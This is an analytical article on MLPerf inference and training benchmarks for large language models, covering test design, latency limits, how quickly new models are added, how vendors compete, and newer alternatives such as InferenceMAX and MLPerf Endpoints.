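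The test combines 5,000 questions from OpenOrca, 5,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K collection and 5,000 programming tasks from the MBXP collection. It uses ROUGE to score only the OpenOrca answers. The final answer to a maths problem must be exactly right, and code must pass a set of tests on the first attempt. These checks catch errors, such as a wrong digit, that barely affect a ROUGE score.

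MLCommons limited the programming tasks to six languages that Mixtral handles well, because if the model already failed most tasks in a language, errors caused by low-precision arithmetic would be hard to detect. The first round had eight submissions with 34 results, all from systems with NVIDIA GPUs.

### Longer inputs and longer answers

The Llama 3.1 405B test, added in April 2025, has an average input of 9,400 tokens and an average output of 680. Because the input is about 14 times as long as the output, processing the prompt matters much more than in a test with short questions, so MLCommons allows 6 seconds for the first token.

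MLCommons said in its press release for the round that the test covers question answering, maths and code, but its task force said that the test covers summarising government reports, answering questions about long documents and finding facts hidden in irrelevant text. The task force's account is more likely to be correct, because the task force built the test and named the data sets. It used ROUGE-L to score the summaries and exact matching to score tasks with a definite answer.

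For this model, AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025) reported that a new NVIDIA system had up to 30 times the throughput of an H200 system. The new system had 72 GPUs and the H200 system had eight, so throughput per GPU was up to about 3.3 times as high.

In the next round, NVIDIA assigned the prompt and generation phases to separate GPUs so it could tune each group for its phase. Under tighter interactive limits, throughput per GPU was nearly 1.5 times that of an eight-GPU system that ran both phases together. Some of that gain may have come from the larger machine's connections, which link 72 GPUs directly.

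MLPerf added DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in September 2025. It works through a problem in writing before giving its answer. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The test's prompts include competition maths, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. They average 800 tokens, while the replies average 3,880 and can run to 20,000.

MLCommons counts the reasoning tokens when it measures speed but scores only the final answer. The 2-second limit for the first token therefore applies to the start of the reasoning. A user who sees only the answer could wait several minutes for it.

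The table applies the earlier formula to an average reply in each test.

| Test | Average reply | TTFT limit | TPOT limit | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 294 tokens | 2 s | 200 ms | 61 s |
| Llama 2 70B Interactive | 294 tokens | 0.45 s | 40 ms | 12 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 680 tokens | 6 s | 175 ms | 125 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B, interactive | 680 tokens | 4.5 s | 80 ms | 59 s |
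| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,880 tokens | 2 s | 80 ms | 312 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 tokens | 2 s | 100 ms | 9 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, interactive | 73 tokens | 0.5 s | 30 ms | 2.7 s |

In September 2025, MLCommons replaced GPT-J with Llama 3.1 8B but kept the same news articles. It also changed the scoring to match the other language tests, measuring speed in tokens per second and setting separate time limits for the first token and the later ones.

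The limits greatly reduce throughput on DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's newest system at the time, with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, generated 5,842 tokens per second per GPU offline but 2,907 in the server scenario. Offline, it was 45% faster per GPU than the previous Blackwell system.

### Why did Llama 2 70B get faster?

MLCommons reported that submissions to the Llama 2 70B test rose 2.5-fold in the year to April 2025, when the test overtook ResNet-50. Over the same year, the median score doubled and the best score rose 3.3-fold. In September, 24 of the 27 submitters entered the test. insideHPC reported that the best results in some scenarios had improved by up to another 50% in six months.

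Software accounts for part of the increase. The H100 became 1.5 times as fast on Llama 2 70B over the year to April 2025, although the chip itself did not change. On GPT-J, NVIDIA used software to make the H100 2.4 times as fast offline and 2.9 times as fast in the server scenario within six months. NVIDIA partly credited in-flight batching, in which the system starts a new request as soon as one reply is finished instead of waiting for the rest of the group.

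The H200 has the same basic design as the H100, but its larger, faster memory made it up to 28% faster on Llama 2 70B at the same power. NVIDIA then improved the cooling and raised the power from 700 to 1,000 watts, which made it about 45% faster than the H100.

The largest jump in speed came with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which can calculate with four-bit numbers. The parameters of Llama 2 70B fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits but about 35 at four bits. With the smaller format, the chip reads less from memory for each token and can do more calculations per second. In August 2024, one Blackwell B200 was 3.7 times as fast as an H100 offline and four times as fast in the server scenario. NVIDIA did not separate the effect of the new chip from that of the new number format.

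If software made other systems 1.5 times as fast, as it did the H100, then new chips, four-bit arithmetic and any increase in system size would account for the remaining factor of 2.2 in the 3.3-fold improvement (3.3 ÷ 1.5 = 2.2). This estimate is rough because the fastest system in 2024 may not have used H100s, and software written for a new chip may improve at a different rate.

Hodak said at a press briefing covered by AIwire that systems using four-bit arithmetic still met MLPerf's accuracy targets. AMD entered its first four-bit results in the open division in September 2025 and said that they also satisfied the closed division's rules. For Llama 2 70B, meeting the target means matching ROUGE scores, which can miss factual errors. DeepSeek-R1 offers stronger evidence that answers remain good, because NVIDIA converted most of its parameters to four bits and still kept 99% of the reference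 model's accuracy on a test that requires exact answers and working code.

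## Can MLPerf keep up with frontier AI?

MLPerf has caught up considerably, but only with open-weight models, whose parameters submitters can download. By 2024 the Inference suite was adding new open-weight models about eight months after their release, compared with two to three years for the first generative tests. It can't use most leading closed models, because every submitter has to run the same model on its own machine.

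### How task forces choose a model

MLCommons named four criteria for choosing the model in its Llama 2 70B test. The licence had to let submitters, and ideally the public, use the model freely. The task force also considered how easily engineers could deploy the model, how popular it was and how good its answers were. It judged popularity by activity on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

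The task force rejected GPT-175B, Falcon-40B, Falcon-180B and BLOOMZ. MLCommons said GPT-175B would have needed far more engineering work, but it gave no separate reasons for the others. A permissive licence was evidently not enough, since Falcon-40B had an Apache 2.0 licence, which MLCommons named as a suitable kind. Llama 2 had a more restrictive licence and needed Meta's support before members could use it.

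MLCommons considered four models for its first mixture-of-experts (MoE) test: Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B, DBRX from Databricks and Grok from xAI. It chose Mixtral 8x7B because many companies used it, it handled several kinds of problem well and it could run on a wide range of processors. The other three each had more than 130 billion parameters, compared with 46.7 billion for Mixtral 8x7B.

For Training, MLCommons also wanted models of different sizes, and Llama 2 70B filled the gap between BERT and GPT-3. When MLCommons replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, architecture was the most important factor, because GPT-3 lacked several features that had become common in newer models. Meta had also published a detailed account of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which made the test easier to build.

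These criteria exclude closed models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developers do not release the parameters. GPT-3 was a partial exception because OpenAI kept the parameters private but had published the design, so MLCommons could train its own version.

MLCommons argued that Llama 3.1 405B was similar in architecture and scale to leading models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the architecture or scale of those models, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Outsiders can compare the models' scores on quality tests, but models with similar scores may need very different amounts of computation.

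### How long does it take to add a model?

The table measures the delay from a model's release to its first MLPerf results, using exact dates and rounding to the nearest month.

| Model | Released | First results | Suite | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | June 2023 | Training | 37 |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | September 2023 | Inference | 27 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | March 2024 | Inference | 8 |
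| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | August 2024 | Inference | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | April 2025 | Inference | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | June 2025 | Training | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Inference | 8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | April 2026 | Inference | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | June 2026 | Training | 18 |

The delay comes mainly from the work that follows a proposal, not from slowness in noticing new models. MLCommons received the proposal to use Llama 3.1 405B for MLPerf Training in July 2024, the month Meta released the model. Evaluating the proposal, building the test, and running and reviewing the entries took the next ten months.

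Training tests take longer to build than inference tests. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two models have the same size and basic design. The Inference suite included that design nine months before the Training suite did. An inference test can use the finished model as it is, but a large training test needs many trial runs first, as the GPT-3 test did.

A model also keeps ageing after its first MLPerf round. In April 2026, Kanter (2026) reported in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* that Llama 2 70B, then nearly three years old, was still the most popular Inference test.

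### The case for older tests

An unchanged test lets buyers compare systems from different years. Kanter reported that some systems ran Llama 2 70B 50% faster than in the previous round, a comparison that is possible only because the model and rules stayed the same. Older tests are also often cheaper to run. The LoRA test runs on a single machine, whereas the Llama 3.1 405B training test needs hundreds of GPUs.

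MLCommons has also argued that an old model can be a good proxy for a newer one. By the time its LoRA test appeared, Meta had replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3. The task force said that most layers were the same in the two models, so a system's speed per training step on Llama 2 should closely track its speed on Llama 3.

That argument is convincing for these two models. The 70-billion-parameter versions both have 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The main difference in size is the vocabulary, which grew from 32,000 tokens to 128,256. Llama uses one large matrix to read tokens and another to predict them, so the extra parameters come to

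2 × (128,256 − 32,000) × 8,192 ≈ 1.6 billion

or about 2% of the model. A chip that is fast on one should be fast on the other.

### Where the proxy argument breaks down

Llama 2 70B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of 671 billion (5.5%), and GPT-OSS 120B uses 5.1 billion of 117 billion (4.4%). A system running DeepSeek-V3 must therefore store about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, which makes memory capacity and the connections between chips more important relative to calculation speed.

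Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found signs in *InferenceMAX™* that this can change which chip is the better buy. On Llama 3 70B, NVIDIA's B200 produced long answers more cheaply than AMD's MI355X. On GPT-OSS 120B, the MI355X produced summaries more cheaply when each user received fewer than 225 tokens per second. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed and AMD's software for Llama still needed work. Even so, the Llama result could have misled a buyer planning to run GPT-OSS.

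Replies in the test of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, are about 13 times as long as those in the Llama 2 70B test, so generation speed has a much larger effect on the user's wait. Speculative decoding can increase that speed by having a small add-on guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together. Chen and colleagues found that this could give each DeepSeek-R1 user two to three times the speed at the same cost, and said most leading labs already used it. MLPerf had no standard for the technique until April 2026.

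**Long contexts and agents.** An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and adding each result to the text it reads next. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the median request to DeepSeek V4 Pro in SemiAnalysis' agent test had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Questions in MLPerf's Llama 2 70B test have at most 1,024 tokens.

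Most of an agent's input repeats earlier turns. An efficient system sends each new request to the GPU whose key-value cache already covers those turns. If the request goes to the wrong GPU, the system has to process the whole history again. In one setup that Quilici and colleagues examined, the system found only 29% of the input in its cache, although 96% could have been there.

A system can therefore handle short questions well and long agent sessions badly. Quilici and colleagues reported that AMD's MI355X could serve short, single-turn requests to Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the day the model came out. But the same chip was unusable for long agent sessions in the first week with the standard version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

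They still defended simpler tests as a way to isolate the speed of the chip and its basic software. The Llama 2 70B test remains useful for that but is a poor guide to how well a complete system will serve agents.

### Do vendors compete on the same tests?

Companies can choose their tests and the size of their machines, so many claims of victory are hard to compare. In Inference v6.1, in September 2026, AMD had the fastest DeepSeek-R1 results in the offline and server scenarios. It used 512 GPUs, while NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 entries used 288, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). AMD's lead is therefore evidence that it can run a large cluster well, but not that its chips are faster.

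MLPerf's defence is that it publishes system sizes, so readers can adjust for them. Dividing the result by the number of GPUs helps, but it can be unfair to large systems because coordinating more GPUs adds overhead.

Another complaint is that NVIDIA's rivals often don't enter the full set of tests. NVIDIA said that only its platform had results on every new model and scenario in Inference v6.0. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) made a similar claim about every test in Training v6.1. This does not mean that NVIDIA was alone in each test, but rivals do sometimes avoid the new ones. AMD entered LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B and Flux.1 in Training v6.0 but skipped both new MoE tests, according to *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026).

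NVIDIA also has a large role in building the tests. Its engineers chaired or co-chaired the task forces behind three of the five models added in Inference v6.0. Early involvement may help a company prepare its software. However, AMD engineers worked on some of the same task forces, and every submitter had to follow the same published rules.

MLCommons can point to broad participation. Training v6.0 had 24 submitters and 13 kinds of accelerator, and MLCommons (2026) said both MoE tests drew many results. Inference v6.0 also had 24 submitters, which Kanter called a record, but insideHPC had named 27 submitters in September 2025. Many submitters are server makers and cloud companies that use NVIDIA's chips, so the number of submitters can overstate the competition between chip designers.

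Google's record of taking part in MLPerf is mixed. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim criticised Google's absence from Inference v6.0, but Kanter listed Google as a submitter. Both could be right if Google did not enter its own chips. Google has taken part more visibly in Training. Schilling (2026) reported in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google kept pace as NVIDIA scaled up to 10,240 GPUs.

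SemiAnalysis also objects that participants in existing benchmarks often submit software built specially for the test, so customers may not get the same speed. MLPerf's published code partly addresses this. The Decoder reported that in Inference v6.0, nine partners submitted results on AMD hardware within 4% of AMD's own. This is good evidence that others can repeat AMD's results, but it does not show that ordinary customers run the same software.

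### Are two rounds a year enough?

Software can improve substantially between rounds. NVIDIA reported that its B200's throughput on GPT-OSS 120B, at about 100 tokens per second per user, nearly doubled between the model's release on 5 August 2025 and 9 October. Because deadlines are fixed, vendors' newest results can miss the review process. The Decoder noted that AMD had advertised results that came after the Inference v6.0 deadline and that MLCommons had not verified.

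SemiAnalysis gave this problem as its reason for launching InferenceMAX, later renamed InferenceX, in October 2025. Chen and colleagues argued that benchmarks run at a fixed time quickly go out of date. InferenceMAX tests hundreds of chips every night and estimates the cost and power needed to produce a million tokens or more. It added GPT-OSS 120B about two months after the model's release and six months before MLPerf did.

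The first version of SemiAnalysis's benchmark had weaknesses that MLPerf's slower process is designed to prevent. It used random text, which made caching irrelevant, and it did not yet include regular checks of answer quality. Its rules also didn't say whether systems could warm up before the test. NVIDIA warmed up its systems, and AMD noticed only near the end of development. SemiAnalysis then banned warm-up and lengthened the DeepSeek test.

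SemiAnalysis faces the same obstacle as MLPerf with closed models. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek's design as a stand-in for OpenAI's larger models, and Quilici and colleagues later used Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's. Both choices rely on guesses about unpublished designs. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a third benchmark that replays coding-agent sessions, and publishes results on a rolling basis. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* says the company also made its sessions with open models.

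MLCommons announced its own alternative, MLPerf Endpoints, in March 2026. MLCommons (2026) did not mention SemiAnalysis but conceded the main point, writing that new models made six-month cycles "feel like geological time". Under the new system, submitters can publish results whenever they are ready, and MLCommons promised to keep peer review and audits.

Rolling submissions will remove only part of the eight-month delay. With rounds six months apart, a finished test waits an average of three months for the next round. The rest is spent choosing the model, building the test and preparing entries, so MLCommons also has to speed up that work.

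### What changed in 2026?

| Release | Month | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v6.0 | April | GPT-OSS 120B, interactive DeepSeek-R1, image understanding, text-to-video, recommendation and object detection |
| Training v6.0 | June | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B |
| Inference v6.1 | September | Retrieval and agents on edge devices |
| Training v6.1 | November | Reinforcement learning |
| Endpoints v1.0 | November | Coding and business agents |

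Inference v6.0 addressed some of the problems with reasoning models. The interactive DeepSeek-R1 test allows speculative decoding and sets limits of 1.5 seconds for the first token and 15 milliseconds for each later one. An average reply must finish in about 60 seconds, compared with 312 under the server limits. To keep the comparison fair, MLCommons requires everyone to use DeepSeek's own add-on for guessing tokens and forbids training it further.

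The GPT-OSS 120B test is less demanding than its description as a reasoning test suggests. MLCommons checks accuracy on hard maths, science and coding problems, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. But it measures speed on summaries of medical articles, with the model set to low reasoning effort and replies averaging 1,250 tokens. The score is therefore a poor guide to speed on long reasoning. MLCommons did add a useful safeguard that runs the science questions in performance mode to check that a system has not sacrificed accuracy for speed.

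Training v6.0 filled a larger gap by adding pretraining tests for sparse language models. Shriya Rishab, co-chair of the Training working group, said in the MLCommons press release that all the major new generative models of the previous two years had used sparse designs such as MoE. By that account, the suite had lacked a language-model pretraining test of the industry's main approach for two years. The smaller addition, GPT-OSS 20B, also helps with cost because it runs on one machine with eight GPUs.

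The larger DeepSeek-V3 test may soon become too short for the biggest systems, as the LoRA test has. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 2.02 minutes with 8,192 GPUs.

Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes the September additions as tests of retrieval-augmented generation and edge agents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. The agent test covers edge devices, which run models locally instead of in a data centre.

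Training v6.1 added reinforcement learning, which the LoRA task force had passed over. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, receives scores for them and learns to produce more of the high-scoring ones. A system therefore has to generate text and update the model in the same job, a combination the older Training tests did not measure.

### MLPerf Endpoints

Endpoints makes the biggest change to how MLPerf works. Its client program sends requests over a network to any system with a standard interface, including a commercial cloud service. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* sets a goal of supporting new models on the day they are released. In principle, the client could time a closed model through its provider's service, but it could not compare different chips running that model unless the provider offered a choice of hardware.

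Endpoints produces a curve instead of a single score. Each submitter runs the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests, and the curve shows how total throughput changes with the speed each user gets. MLCommons joins the measured points with steps rather than a smooth line, so submitters get no credit for speeds they never reached.

The agent test came from a task force whose chairs were from NVIDIA and Intel. The test contains more than 900 sessions and 30,000 turns, according to *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026). The coding sessions build up a long history, while the business sessions are shorter but share a very large set of instructions. Good use of the cache improves results on both. According to NVIDIA (2026), the median context in the longer sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the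 300th.

Endpoints checks the model's tool calls against reference values during the speed run. A separate evaluation, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether the model can fix real software problems. This setup is much closer to agent work than the single questions in the Llama 2 70B test.

MLCommons is also updating the models in its benchmarks faster. Its agent test used Kimi K2.6 in July and Kimi K3 in the November results. Those results came 11 weeks after SemiAnalysis launched its own agent test with Kimi K3, whereas the gap for GPT-OSS 120B was six months.

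The greater speed has a cost. MLPerf used to publish results only after review, but Endpoints v1.0 displayed provisional results for NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system while verification was still pending. NVIDIA used them to advertise more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of its GB300 system, whose results MLCommons had verified. The figures behind the claim are:

| System | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second | Power | Tokens per second per kilowatt |
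|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 32 | 1,024 | 41,414 | 100.9 kW | 410 |
| GB300 | 48 | 48 | 2,210 | 60 kW | 37 |

The ratio is about 11, so NVIDIA's arithmetic is correct, but the comparison depends on which points each submitter measured. Each result must deliver at least 50 tokens per second per user. The GB300 result delivered 56.2 and the Vera Rubin result delivered 50.4, so an extra GB300 measurement closer to 50 might have narrowed the gap.

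Peer review can catch broken rules and faulty measurements, as it did in the first Inference round, though it can't settle which points make the fairest comparison. Buyers can see a provisional Endpoints result, and vendors can advertise it, before that review is complete.
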